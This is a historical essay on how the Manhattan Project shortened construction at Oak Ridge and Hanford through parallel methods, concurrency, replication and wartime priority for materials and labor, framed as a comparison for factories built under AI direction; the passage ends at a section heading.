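# Building the Manhattan Project's plants in parallel, and what it implies for factories and laboratories built under AI direction

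## What the project had to build, and how a crash program saves time

The Manhattan Project was the American program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, with British and Canadian help. Leslie Groves, an Army engineer, directed it from September 1942, and much of the work was heavy construction. Between 1943 and 1945, contractors built three kinds of uranium plant and a pilot reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and three far larger reactors at Hanford, Washington. They broke ground before any of these processes had worked at production scale. In *The Manhattan Project*, an official history from the US Department of Energy, Gosling (2010) counts two and a half years from the start of 1943 to the bombing of Hiroshima. The project cost about $2 billion.

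A crash program accepts much higher cost and a greater risk of waste in order to finish sooner. The Manhattan Project is the example people usually cite to show how far a determined builder can shorten the time it takes to create new industrial plants. It may well be good evidence, but its builders also had the impetus of a world war, ample money and a secrecy that spared them most peacetime politics, so nobody can credit the speed to any one method without first separating these causes. The same question has lately come up about AI systems, which may come to plan the design, purchasing and construction of many factories and laboratories at once.

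### Why a bomb needed factories

When a neutron strikes the nucleus of a uranium-235 atom, the nucleus can split, releasing energy and a few more neutrons. Those neutrons can split more nuclei in a chain reaction, which in a large enough lump of the right material can run fast enough to explode. Natural uranium cannot explode this way because more than 99 percent of it is uranium-238, a heavier form that cannot keep such a reaction going. Only 0.7 percent is uranium-235, about one atom in 140. A uranium bomb therefore requires enrichment, which means raising the share of uranium-235, in this case far above the natural level.

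The two forms, or isotopes, are hard to separate because they are the same element and behave alike in chemical reactions. Their weights differ by three neutrons, or a little over one percent. Every wartime enrichment method relied on that small difference, so each had to repeat a weak separation many times or run many machines side by side. A laboratory instrument could already separate the isotopes in 1940, but according to Gosling it would have taken 27,000 years to produce one gram. In November 1941 a scientific committee estimated that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms. Even 2 kilograms would have taken 54 million such instruments a year.

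Plutonium offered a way around the problem. Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley discovered it in early 1941. It forms when uranium-238, the plentiful isotope, absorbs neutrons inside a nuclear reactor (then called a "pile"), and because it is a different element, chemists can extract it from the uranium. In theory, that looked cheaper and simpler than separating isotopes. But no reactor existed until December 2, 1942, when Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started one that contained 400 tons of graphite and produced half a watt. The chemistry was even further from industrial use. A full-scale plant would have to scale up the laboratory procedure about a billionfold, and operators would have to run it by remote control from behind thick concrete, because uranium fresh from a reactor is intensely radioactive.

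Producing either material therefore required factories. The National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* describes both paths as expensive and unproven. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Building the Bomb* (2014), the hardest part of the project was engineering the material and the bomb's mechanism, and the basic theory was easy by comparison.

Physicists had four ideas for enrichment. One, the electromagnetic method, sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter atoms more sharply, so the two isotopes land in separate collectors. Ernest Lawrence, head of Berkeley's Radiation Laboratory, championed this method, and the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge was built to use it. The plant's separating units stood in groups called racetracks.

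The K-25 plant, also at Oak Ridge, used gaseous diffusion, which depends on a porous membrane called the barrier. Lighter gas molecules pass through it slightly more readily than heavier ones. One pass separates them very little, so the plant needed a long chain of stages, with the output of each feeding the next.

In thermal diffusion, a liquid uranium compound fills the gap between a hot inner pipe and a cold outer one. The lighter isotope tends to gather near the hot wall and rise to the top. Philip Abelson developed the method for the Navy, outside Groves's project, and Oak Ridge did not get its own version, S-50, until 1944.

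The centrifuge spins uranium gas in a cylinder, much as a dairy separates cream, and the lighter isotope collects nearer the center. Many scientists had thought it the most promising of the four methods. But the model machines vibrated so badly that parts kept failing, and the project's leaders dropped the method in November 1942 without building a plant.

The reactor route led first to X-10 at Oak Ridge, an air-cooled pilot reactor with a chemical separation plant, and then to the water-cooled reactors at Hanford. At both sites, workers loaded slugs of uranium into channels through a block of graphite, left them while neutrons turned a little of the uranium into plutonium, and then moved them to a chemical plant to extract the plutonium.

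### The ordinary order of work

In peacetime, a chemical company develops a new process one step at a time. Chemists first show in the laboratory that the process works. Engineers then build a pilot plant, a small working plant that exposes faults while they are still cheap to fix. They use the results to design the full-scale plant, and contractors start building only after the design is finished. Finally, operators commission the plant, which means starting, repairing and adjusting it until it produces reliably.

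This order is slow because each step waits for the one before. Companies accept the delay because a mistake costs far more in a full-sized building than on a bench. In the Manhattan Project, for example, engineers had picked a chemical for one of the later steps in plutonium extraction, but staff at the Oak Ridge pilot plant found that an earlier candidate suited the job and the chosen one did not. Hanford's designers switched to the earlier candidate. Gosling calls this the normal relationship between a pilot plant and a production plant.

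Hanford's builders did not wait for results from X-10, the project's pilot plant (a "semi-works" in the wording of the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History). They broke ground for the first reactor complex on August 27, 1943, ten weeks before X-10 started up. Gosling therefore goes too far in saying that the leaders eliminated the pilot stage entirely. By Gosling's account, the decision went against all manufacturing practice and led to shutdowns and endless troubleshooting. Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020) quotes two management scholars who tell the story in their seminars and find that experienced project managers react to it with distaste.

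### Parallel approach, concurrency and replication

Accounts of the project's speed tend to run together three different ways of saving time.

The parallel approach means pursuing two or more methods for the same goal at once. William Abernathy and Richard Rosenbloom set out the reasoning in the late 1960s in *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects*. When every method is uncertain and nobody can pick the best one early, keeping several alive gives better information and a hedge against failure. The builder avoids the delay of finding out late that the only method does not work and starting again with another, though no single plant goes up any faster. Suppose each of three methods has a 40 percent chance of working by some deadline. A builder who backs all three then has a 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 percent, chance that at least one works. That calculation assumes that the methods fail independently,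 which is optimistic. Lenfle's *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (2011) recounts that the electromagnetic and gaseous-diffusion plants were both in serious trouble in the spring of 1944.

Concurrency means researching, designing and building a plant at the same time instead of in sequence. Groves wrote later that he had decided almost from the beginning to "abandon completely all normal orderly procedures" and to build on the most meager laboratory data. He had overlapped stages on earlier jobs, but according to Lenfle, including basic research in the overlap was new. Full concurrency shortens a project from the combined length of its steps toward the length of the longest one. The drawback is rework, because builders have to guess at what the unfinished research will show.

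The guesses could be very rough. In October 1942 Groves asked scientists in Chicago how accurately they had estimated the material needed for each bomb. He expected to hear 25 or 50 percent. They told him the estimate was right to within a factor of ten, so a hundred pounds could mean ten or a thousand. Groves could save time by designing a plant while research continued, but he could not know how big the plant should be.

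Replication means building further copies of a plant or unit whose design already exists. S-50 is the clearest example. It had 2,142 uniform columns, and its designers patterned it closely on a 100-column pilot plant that the Navy was building in Philadelphia, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *S-50 Plant*. The contractor had to build "twenty-one duplicates" of the Navy's plant, a phrase Lenfle takes from the project's official history. Replication saves time because most of the design work is over, suppliers can make the same part repeatedly, and crews can put up many units at once. It also copies any fault in the original. Groves approved S-50 in June 1944, before the Navy had finished its pilot plant, so the replication also involved some concurrency.

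Replication and the parallel approach both mean building several things at the same time, but only the parallel approach hedges against a flawed design. Four racetracks of one design give more output than one, but a flaw in the design can stop all four. Y-12 and K-25 relied on different physics, so a bad barrier at K-25 did not affect the magnets at Y-12. In 1945 the three Oak Ridge enrichment plants operated together, each passing its product to the next. The National Park Service's *Enriching Uranium* presents them as designed to work that way, but the original plans did not include S-50, and in Lenfle's reading the leaders treated their methods as competitors until the crisis of mid-1944.

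A hypothetical bakery can illustrate all three. A baker who has never made gluten-free bread agrees to supply 600 gluten-free loaves for a festival. She has three candidate recipes, and each takes two days to try. A suitable oven takes four days to arrive and bakes 60 loaves a day. If she works in order, and only the last recipe succeeds, she needs six days for trials, four for delivery and ten for baking, a total of 20 days. If assistants try all three recipes at once (the parallel approach), the trials take two days and the total falls to 16. If she also orders the oven on the first morning, before she knows which recipe will succeed (concurrency), the trials finish while she waits for delivery and the total falls to 14. If she orders five identical ovens instead of one (replication), the baking takes two days and the total falls to six.

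Once the oven is on order, faster recipe trials save her no more time, because delivery and baking now make up the critical path, the chain of dependent steps that sets the earliest finishing date. Each time saving has also added risk. She has paid for two recipes she will not use, and if the winning one needs a steam oven, she owns five ovens of the wrong kind.

### The plants and their dates

Most of the dates below come from Gosling. The groundbreaking date for S-50 and the April 1945 entry for K-25 come from the K-25 History Center's *Power House Area / S-50*. Histories disagree on the entries marked "disputed".

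| Plant | Start of construction | First operation | First useful output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y-12, Oak Ridge (electromagnetic) | February 18, 1943 | Fall 1943 | February 1944: enriched uranium for Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory |
| X-10, Oak Ridge (pilot reactor) | February 1943 | November 4, 1943 | Spring 1944: plutonium samples for Los Alamos |
| K-25, Oak Ridge (gaseous diffusion) | June 1943 (site), September 1943 (main building) | January or March 1945 (disputed) | By April 1945: slightly enriched uranium |
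| First Hanford reactor | August 27, 1943 | September 27, 1944 | February 2, 1945: first plutonium at Los Alamos |
| S-50, Oak Ridge (thermal diffusion) | July 6, 1944 | October 1944 to March 1945 (disputed) | October 1944 at the earliest (disputed) |

Y-12 took about a year from groundbreaking to first useful output, and Hanford took about 17 months. But according to the National Park Service, there was not enough enriched uranium and plutonium for the first bombs until mid-1945. At Y-12, getting from the first shipment to an adequate supply therefore took longer than the construction before it, partly because contractors were still enlarging the plant. Gosling gives conflicting accounts of that first shipment. In his chronology, Y-12 sent 200 grams of uranium-235 to Los Alamos in February 1944, but in his main text, the plant made about 200 grams of material that was 12 percent uranium-235,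 or about 24 grams of the isotope, and sent only samples of it.

These dates don't show how much time the project saved, because that depends on how long the same plants would have taken at an ordinary pace. Lenfle thinks that managers with more time would probably have done the basic research first, and that the bomb would then have come years later. That is plausible, but K-25 was built only once, so we can't compare its schedule with that of the same plant built in the ordinary order.

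A plant's construction time also depends on which start date is used. Work on the cooling-water plant for the first Hanford reactor began on August 27, 1943, and work on the reactor itself began in February 1944, so the reactor's construction took 13 months counted from the first date or less than eight from the second. For K-25, Lenfle dates the start of production to January 1945 and Gosling to March 12, perhaps because the plant came into use section by section.

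The histories disagree most about S-50. The K-25 History Center says the contractor finished the plant and delivered its first product to Y-12 by the end of October 1944, "just 69 days" after the start, although the dates it gives are 117 days apart. The National Park Service puts the start of operation in late fall. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes the plant as "almost complete" during the winter, and Gosling's chronology gives March 1945 as the start of operation. The early dates probably refer to the first columns and the late ones to the whole plant, since a plant made of 2,142 separate columns can start in pieces. Depending on which history is cited for the speed of replication at S-50, the plant took under four months or about eight.

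## 1941 to 1942: the decision to keep several routes and skip pilot plants

At the end of 1941 the people running American uranium research still planned to follow roughly the usual order, building pilot plants before factories. A year later President Franklin Roosevelt approved full-scale plants for gaseous diffusion and plutonium, and a smaller electromagnetic plant, although the Columbia University team developing gaseous diffusion had not yet produced any uranium-235.

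### From one method to five

The first serious proposal was to back a single method. In July 1941 a British group, the MAUD Committee, concluded that about ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make a bomb, which could be ready in about two years. According to Gosling, the committee wanted gaseous diffusion on a massive scale and dismissed the electromagnetic method, the centrifuge, thermal diffusion and plutonium. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who headed the U.S. government's wartime research office, asked a committee under the physicist Arthur Compton to check the British findings. Compton reported on November 6, 1941 that separating enough uranium-235 would cost $50 million to $100 million.

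In October 1941, Roosevelt told Bush to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but to stop short of production. Bush's plans that December followed this instruction. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, he expected to spend four or five million dollars on physics, engineering plans and pilot plants, and to hand the project over to the Army when full-scale construction started. In January 1942, members of the government's uranium committee, code-named S-1, estimated when each method would produce results. Henry Smyth, a physicist on the committee, says these forecasts were no more than guesses.

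By March, Bush was more hopeful, partly because Lawrence had made enriched samples at Berkeley with a converted cyclotron. He told Roosevelt that a bomb was possible in 1944, and Roosevelt replied that time was "very much of the essence". Very few people were in a position to object. *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* (Bush, 1942) lists five men, including Bush, who were considering general policy.

James Conant, one of the five, was a chemist and the president of Harvard who oversaw the uranium work for Bush. In the spring of 1942 he wrote to Bush that dropping some methods early might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". Some histories date the letter to April and others to May. May is more likely, because Smyth summarizes a May 14 memorandum that makes the same argument, while the April 1 memorandum he describes was about heavy water.

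In the May memorandum Conant counted five methods that seemed about equally likely to succeed. Three would enrich uranium, by centrifuge, gaseous diffusion or electromagnetic separation. The other two were reactors for making plutonium, one using graphite to slow the neutrons and one using heavy water. Taking all five to production would cost $500 million, at least five times what Compton had estimated for separation six months earlier.

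Conant's horse-race argument was more about delay than outright failure. A method could work and still deliver a year later than another. If each of the five methods was equally likely to be the fastest, a committee that dropped two would have had a 40 percent chance of dropping the fastest. It would then have built a slower plant without knowing that a faster one had been possible.

### The May recommendation

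On May 23 the S-1 leaders recommended pilot plants and full production planning for four methods, counting the two kinds of reactor as one. Most of these leaders were running the work on one of the methods. Lawrence had the electromagnetic method, Compton had the reactors, and the chemist Harold Urey had gaseous diffusion and part of the centrifuge work. They thought six bombs might be ready by July 1944, but they could not agree on which method would meet that date.

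That left Conant with two unattractive choices, as Hershberg explains in *Conant & the Bomb*. He could support what he called a "Napoleonic" program on every front, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, or back one method and perhaps end up with no bomb. He chose the first, mainly because of Germany. If several methods looked workable to American scientists, he reasoned, German scientists would probably get one to work too, and they might already be a year ahead. He wrote that "three months' delay might be fatal."

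Bush and Conant sent the recommendation up for approval on June 13. They argued that the effort was too new for anyone to concentrate safely on a single method, and they proposed to begin with the parts that interfered least with other war work. Roosevelt approved four days later. Bush hoped to cut the four methods to one or two within six months.

### Planning a plant without knowing its size

By the end of the summer, no route had proved best. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer's group at Berkeley had concluded that a bomb would need about twice as much material as scientists had thought six months before. In October, scientists in Chicago told Groves that their estimate of the amount was accurate only to within a factor of ten. In an extract from his memoir published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he compared himself to a caterer who must be ready for anywhere between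 ten and a thousand guests.

The planning figures from two months later show what he meant. They appear in *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942; National Security Archive copy), which Bush signed on December 15. The planners wanted about one bomb a month and assumed each would need 25 kilograms of uranium-235, so they proposed a diffusion plant that would make one kilogram a day and cost about $150 million.

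Suppose the 25-kilogram figure was accurate only to within a factor of ten. If a bomb needed 2.5 kilograms, the plant would produce enough for 12 bombs a month, and most of it would be unnecessary. If a bomb needed 250 kilograms, the plant would take more than eight months to supply one. Producing a bomb a month would then take more than eight such plants, which would cost about $1.25 billion if each cost the same, compared with Bush's estimate of $400 million for the entire program.

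The actual estimate rose less than that, from 5–10 kilograms in June to 15–25 in December. Bush gave this increase as one reason the program had become more expensive. The other was that he had hoped to be down to one or two methods by then and still had three.

A mistake about a plant's size matters less if the builders can add capacity in pieces. Bush expected them to enlarge the electromagnetic plant while they were still constructing it. But Conant expected no enriched uranium from the gaseous diffusion plant until all of it was running, so its designers had to commit to a size early, using the same poor estimate.

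### November and December: cutting and ranking

When Groves took over in September 1942, he announced that he would choose the most promising process or processes before the end of the year. Lawrence's electromagnetic method was ahead by then, and the S-1 Executive Committee, which had replaced the original committee, considered funding only that method. Conant talked the members out of it.

The centrifuge was the first route to be canceled. Much of the early money for isotope separation had gone to it, but the vibration problem remained unsolved, and a useful plant would have needed tens of thousands of machines. In October Conant called it the "weakest horse". Groves also disliked the pace of the University of Virginia group developing it, and in *General Leslie Groves's Interview Part 3* he complained to the writer Stephane Groueff that they took vacations and worked academic hours. On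 November 12 the Military Policy Committee, a small board that oversaw Groves, canceled the project, and the S-1 Executive Committee ratified the decision two days later. Its supporters kept trying to revive it, and limited research continued.

Thermal diffusion was not a candidate. An earlier committee had rejected it in 1940, and Groves's project left it to the Navy. By Lenfle's count, scientists had identified seven ways of separating uranium by 1941. By mid-November 1942 the project was backing only two of them, plus the reactor.

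None of the three remaining routes was going well. The diffusion team had produced no uranium-235 and had no satisfactory barrier. Nickel was the leading barrier material, but there was serious doubt that anyone could make enough reliable nickel barrier before the war ended. Seaborg's team had produced a microscopic sample of pure plutonium in August, but Fermi had not yet achieved a chain reaction.

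Groves wanted the chemical company DuPont to take on the plutonium work. Its managers told him that mass production by 1945 was possible under the best circumstances, but that they thought the chances were low. DuPont had needed many years to get nylon into mass production, and Groves thought nylon was simple by comparison, according to the passage of his memoir in Isegoria's *It had taken them many years to get nylon into mass production* (2025). He still kept trying to recruit the company.

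At the November meetings the S-1 Executive Committee ranked the electromagnetic plant and the first reactor above gaseous diffusion, with a second reactor last. Within days, British scientists questioned whether the reactor could yield usable plutonium. Compton appealed to Conant for faith, and Conant answered that they needed "works". A group that included Lawrence and Oppenheimer took several days to satisfy itself and Groves that the theory was sound.

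On November 18 Groves then appointed a committee to carry out one more review. Warren Lewis, a chemical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led it, and the other three members who took part came from DuPont. They spent two weeks visiting the laboratories in New York, Chicago and Berkeley and came back with a different ranking.

| Method | S-1 Executive Committee, November 14 | Lewis committee, early December | Bush's report, December 15 |
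|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | Below the electromagnetic plant and the first reactor | Best overall chance; build the full plant at once | Full plant, about $150 million |
| Plutonium reactor | In the top group | Possibly the quickest; build a pilot and full-scale reactors | Full-scale plant, about $100 million |
| Electromagnetic | In the top group | Not practical at its present output; build a small pilot plant | Small plant, about $10 million, likely to grow |

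The Lewis committee objected to the electromagnetic method because of its scale. Lawrence would have needed at least 22,000 of his separating units, as they then performed, to make one kilogram a day. The committee recommended building 110, enough to supply physicists with material for measurements, and said it would reconsider if each unit's output could rise about fivefold. Conant disagreed. He considered uranium a better prospect for a weapon than plutonium, and the electromagnetic method was the only one that might supply enough uranium for a bomb in 1944.

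Conant and the Lewis committee compromised on December 10. The plant in Bush's report was supposed to produce 100 grams a day for about $10 million. The Lewis committee had estimated the same cost for 110 units, but at the output it assumed per unit, producing 100 grams a day would take 2,200. So either Bush was counting on much better units or his cost estimate was far too low. He warned that the plant would probably grow.

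Roosevelt approved the program on December 28. It also included heavy-water plants, in case the graphite reactors performed poorly. Gosling puts the sum in Bush's report at $500 million, but the report itself gives about $400 million, of which the Army had already made $85 million available. Bush added that too much was unknown to estimate the amount even approximately. DuPont was already at work by then. Groves had told the company to start design and construction on December 1, the day before Fermi's reactor first ran.

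### What skipping the pilot stage meant

The Military Policy Committee decided on November 12 to take all three surviving methods directly to full scale. The Lewis committee still wanted a pilot reactor, but on December 9 the S-1 Executive Committee recommended skipping it.

For diffusion, as later for the reactors, the project's leaders kept a pilot plant but did not wait for it. In December 1942 a ten-stage diffusion pilot plant was under construction and due for completion in mid-1943. Bush expected it to help greatly in engineering the full 4,600-unit plant, but he did not intend to delay the full plant's design or construction until the pilot plant was finished. He took the same view of a British model plant due for testing in the spring. According to Smyth, the project also planned the pilot reactor at Oak Ridge alongside the production plants, in the second half of 1942.

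The decision was meant to save time. Bush estimated that, with the best possible access to materials and workers, there was an extremely small chance of producing bombs at the desired rate before June 1944, a somewhat better chance before 1945, and a good chance by the middle of 1945. Waiting for the ten-stage pilot plant would have delayed gaseous diffusion by at least six months, moving its "good chance" to the end of 1945, even if the plant had worked the first time and the engineers had learned everything from it immediately. Groves generally believed that the surest way to fail was to wait for a perfect plan before taking any important step, a view that gives Isegoria's *Nothing would be more fatal to success than to try to arrive* its title.

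The builders risked repeating a basic fault thousands of times. A 4,600-unit plant designed around a bad barrier could be useless, and they might have no time to start again.

The government carried nearly all of the financial risk. Bush asked Roosevelt to authorize contracts under which the government would pay for all the work and cover the contractors against any loss or claim. Bush's December report mentions a very slight possibility of an accident at the reactor plant that would destroy all life over a large area. With the government covering losses, a company could accept a job that its own managers expected to fail, so the contractors' willingness to build was poor evidence that they thought the plants would work.

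### A hedge, or a committee that could not choose?

Good evidence supports the less flattering explanation. Gosling attributes the May recommendation to the committee's inability to pick out a front-runner, and Hershberg thinks Conant backed all four methods out of despair at the lack of consensus. Conant admitted to Bush that he had another motive. Unless he gave "a green light on everybody's hopes and ambitions", disappointed scientists might take their complaints to the country's leading physicists or even to the public. The committee was also made up largely of advocates, who could avoid a fight by letting everyone continue.

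Conant was evasive about it later. In *Interview with Dr. James Conant* (Groueff, 1965), he said that the committee had made the recommendation, that he had not voted, and that only the President could make the decision. He also said he remembered nothing about the meeting, so his account was mostly a reading of the documents in front of him. But he noticed in them that the committee had recommended an all-out effort *if* the urgency justified one, and had left that question to Roosevelt.

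Still, a committee can be unable to choose because it has no good basis for choosing. The favorite kept changing. Many scientists first preferred the centrifuge, the British preferred gaseous diffusion, the S-1 Executive Committee nearly committed everything to the electromagnetic method, and a few weeks later the Lewis committee ranked gaseous diffusion first again. Any of these groups could have picked a single method, but the choice would have been little better than a guess. Conant's argument for keeping several therefore holds up even if he also wanted to keep the peace. He also had a rule to abandon a method only when it was clearly inferior to the others, and he applied it to the centrifuge.

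The hedge was sensible, but "calculated" is too strong a word for it. The forecasts behind it were guesses. In May, the closest Conant came to giving odds for each method was "about equally likely", and the value he put on speed depended on a German program the Americans knew very little about. Bush conceded in December that comparisons with the enemy were "nearly pure speculation". As Gosling notes, the Germans were little closer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning. Conant could not have known that in 1942, and if the Germans had been a year ahead, a good deal of waste would have been justified.

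Keeping several methods also made it less reckless to build without waiting for pilot plants. The protection was only partial, because both uranium plants depended on the same estimate of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, and all three plants would compete for the same workers and materials. They would also compete with the rest of the war effort, and in 1965 Conant thought that all this competition was what "the thing really all turned on". Bush had warned Roosevelt about it in the December report, writing that without the highest priority ratings, the delays might make the project not worth continuing as a wartime effort.

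## 1942 to 1944: how wartime priority supplied land, labor, power and materials

When Bush warned Roosevelt about priority ratings in December 1942, the project as a whole still had only the rating common to war construction. Groves made up for this with a special power to give individual orders the highest rating. Over the next two years, his staff used that power and some stronger ones to get machinery, materials and workers ahead of other customers.

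### How a priority rating worked

American factories had more war orders than they could fill on time, so the government decided whose orders came first. The War Production Board, which Roosevelt set up in January 1942, ran the system. Under its authority, the Army and Navy Munitions Board assigned ratings to military projects and set out the rules for military buyers in its *Priorities Instructions* (1942). A buyer wrote the rating on the purchase order. The manufacturer had to accept the order and schedule it by rating, and could pass the rating on to its own suppliers. The ratings that mattered to the Manhattan Project were, from highest to lowest, AAA, AA-1, AA-2X and AA-3.

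The dates below come from the Manhattan District (1947), the Army engineering office that ran the project and later wrote its own history.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 23, 1942 | The whole project receives AA-3 |
| September 26, 1942 | The project's engineers may give AAA to individual orders |
| February 12, 1943 | They may also give AA-1 and AA-2X to individual orders |
| March 22, 1943 | The whole project rises to AA-2X |
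| July 1, 1944 | The whole project rises to AA-1 |

The AA-3 priority rating had the advantage of drawing no attention. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had barred construction projects from using AA-1, which they reserved for programs such as landing craft, aircraft, rubber and high-octane gasoline.

Groves took over on September 17, 1942, and according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History he secured a higher priority rating within two days. Donald Nelson, the head of the War Production Board, agreed in a letter that the project could use the higher rating, AAA, for any item that would otherwise arrive too late. The board normally wanted a detailed justification for each AAA rating, which Groves's staff could not give without revealing secrets. It therefore let his Washington liaison office issue the ratings and report each one within 24 hours, an authority no other program had.

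In early 1943 the project needed about $5 million of equipment from five General Electric plants, where more than 80 percent of orders already had an AA-1 rating. The company could not schedule the project's order at AA-3, but at AAA the order went ahead of everything else, including AA-1 work that was probably for aircraft, landing craft and the like. Groves thought this was excessive and asked for the power to use AA-1 as well. He expected at least $20 million of similar orders over the next three or four months.

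The later increases in the project's overall priority rating mostly kept it from falling behind, because each time other construction projects were moving up to the same rating.

AAA ratings covered a little over $77 million of the project's orders between October 1942 and March 1946, less than 4 percent of its total cost. Groves's staff mainly used them to clear bottlenecks. Even so, from October 1944 through February 1945 the project received 41 percent of all AAA ratings by value, more than the rest of the Army received.

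In February 1943 the War Production Board began freezing the production schedules for some critical goods because constant reshuffling was reducing factories' output. No priority rating, even AAA, could change a frozen schedule. To change one, a buyer needed a directive, a written order from the board that specified what a particular factory must make and when. The project obtained several thousand directives, more than any other wartime program. From May 1944, Groves could also declare a request an emergency, which gave Army supply officials 24 hours to get it approved or take it to a higher authority.

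The project's last-minute orders disrupted production for other customers at many factories, and officials at the board and in the Army complained about it constantly. Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, told Nelson in January 1944 that the project's needs had not seriously interfered with other important programs. But Patterson had a reason to play down the harm, because he was asking Nelson to put the project ahead of all those programs.

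### Land and power

The Army took the Oak Ridge site by condemnation, which allows a court to give the government possession of land before the price is settled. Patterson authorized the acquisition of 56,000 acres on September 29, 1942, and a federal court issued an order of possession on October 6 that took effect the next day. The Army occupied the first 13 tracts on November 20, and most of the roughly 1,000 families on the site had to leave by mid-January. At the end of May 1943, when crews had been building Y-12 for three months, the Army had agreed on prices for only about 21,700 acres.

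Choosing the site had taken much longer than seizing it. Bush's office had picked the Knoxville area in April 1942, and Army engineers surveyed it in July, but nobody started buying land until Groves arrived.

The area appealed to planners partly because of its electricity supply. They estimated that the plants would need 150,000 kilowatts. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that ran dams and power stations in the region, said it could supply that much if it got priority for some equipment it needed. The estimate was far too low. The project added a 235,000-kilowatt coal-fired power station for K-25, which exceeded what planners had expected the whole site to use. The station gave K-25 a more reliable supply and current at frequencies that the regional grid did not provide, although most of the electricity still came from the Tennessee Valley Authority.

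Hanford drew on the Bonneville Power Administration, another federal agency. In September 1944 the War Production Board ordered Bonneville to supply Hanford first in an emergency, whatever its contracts required. No such emergency occurred. At both sites the project used power systems that the government had already built for other reasons. A high priority rating could put the project first in line for their electricity, but even with one, a new dam could not have been built in a year.

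### Hiring half a million people

The project's contractors went from almost no employees to a peak of 125,310 in about 22 months. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, takes the figure from an Army personnel report and dates the peak to June 1944. Construction employment peaked slightly earlier, in April, at about 90,000.

Contractors had to hire far more people than that because so many left. Among construction workers, monthly turnover averaged 20 percent at Hanford and 17 percent at Oak Ridge. The project made about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, and Wellerstein estimates that roughly half a million people worked on the bomb before the war ended. His estimate is rough because it assumes the same turnover every month and counts anyone hired twice as two people.

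Pay probably mattered more to Hanford construction workers than their stated reasons for resigning suggest. Illness was the most common reason, and only 2 percent complained about wages. But after DuPont cut the work week from 58 hours to 48 in August 1943, against Groves's advice, turnover among electricians, steamfitters and other scarce workers rose sharply. In September Groves ordered a 54-hour week, which increased their take-home pay, and turnover fell.

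Recruiters also had government help. In June 1943 Oak Ridge was short of laborers and in danger of falling behind schedule. The War Manpower Commission, which controlled wartime hiring, arranged for job applicants in six southeastern states, one of the few regions that still had spare workers, to see the project's recruiter before any other employer could make an offer. A commission official could also release men from less essential jobs over their employers' objections. According to the personnel volume of the Manhattan District history, this was the first use of a priority for labor. The commission did not formally give the project top priority for labor nationwide until June 1944, so most of the buildup happened under special arrangements like this one.

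Skilled workers were harder to find. When normal recruiting failed to produce 2,500 more electricians for Hanford and Oak Ridge, Patterson, Groves and the president of the electricians' union agreed to borrow them from other employers for 90 days at a time. For Los Alamos, the commission authorized recruiters to take machinists and toolmakers from other urgent war programs even if their employers protested.

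Pipe fitters were a more basic problem, because the whole country did not have enough to meet the demand. In passages of his memoir in Isegoria's *The demands for copper to be used in defense projects far exceeded* (2025), Groves describes finding union pipe fitters who had been drafted and offering them a release from active duty if they would work at Hanford. The Army lost a soldier for each one who accepted. Groves recalled that these men did about 20 percent more work than the civilians beside them.

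### The silver loan

Y-12 needed huge electromagnets, and copper was the usual material for their coils. But copper was also going into artillery shells, and the project could not take enough of it without seriously disrupting shell production.

Silver conducts electricity slightly better than copper, and the Treasury had a large stock of it. Kenneth Nichols, then deputy head of the Manhattan District, told Treasury officials that the project would need between 5,000 and 10,000 tons. The project eventually borrowed about 14,700 tons, less than a third of the 47,000 tons that Daniel Bell, the Under Secretary of the Treasury, thought he could make available.

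The Treasury released the silver from its depository at West Point and kept listing it on its daily balance sheets so nobody would notice it was gone. The project promised to return an equal amount six months after the war ended. Metal companies cast the bars into billets and rolled them into strips, and the manufacturer Allis-Chalmers wound the strips into magnet coils. Army guards watched the silver until the finished magnets left the factory. Groves valued the loan at more than $300 million and put the loss at 0.035 percent, or about $105,000.

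Using silver in place of copper was the least disruptive way the project dealt with a shortage. An AAA rating on copper would have taken it from shell makers, while the silver had been stored unused in a vault.

### Companies that could start at once

The government hired large companies to design, build and run nearly all of the plants, usually on cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts, which repaid a company's costs and added a set fee. A company cannot sensibly bid a fixed price for a plant that nobody has designed, but under these contracts it could start hiring and ordering while the design was still changing.

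These contracts also sped up purchasing. The War Production Board normally had to approve a contractor's purchases of machine tools and other major equipment that the government would own, but in June 1943 it exempted the project from that requirement.

| Company | Main job | People and experience it brought |
|---|---|---|
| Stone & Webster | Designing and building Y-12 | An engineering and construction company that had surveyed the Oak Ridge site for the Army |
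| DuPont | Building X-10; building and running Hanford | Managers and technical staff from its other businesses |
| Tennessee Eastman | Running Y-12 | Staff from its Kingsport plant and from Eastman Kodak in Rochester |
| M. W. Kellogg | Designing K-25 | A new subsidiary, Kellex, under one of its vice presidents |
| Union Carbide | Running K-25 | Managers from an established chemical company |

DuPont was helping before it knew what the project was. According to the website B Reactor, the company lent chemical engineers to the University of Chicago in August and September 1942 for work that the Army described only as important. On October 3 it agreed to provide engineering under a letter contract, which lets work begin before the full terms are settled. Its managers did not learn about plutonium until November.

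Tennessee Eastman had run government plants before and brought a complete set of wage and salary scales, which other industrial contractors at Oak Ridge largely adopted. Its fee was $22,500 a month plus $7,500 for each of the first seven racetracks and $4,000 for each one after that. With seven racetracks it would earn $75,000 a month, whatever the plant cost to run.

It is hard to say how much time these companies saved, because nobody tried to do the same work with a new organization. They probably helped most at the beginning. DuPont started building X-10 in February 1943, four months after its letter contract, and a new company could easily have spent those months looking for engineers. Established companies had less of an advantage in recruiting construction workers, because they too had to hire most of them on the open market. Their experience also did not prevent bad forecasts. Planners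 expected Y-12 to need 2,500 operating staff, but it eventually had more than 24,000.

### When top priority was not enough

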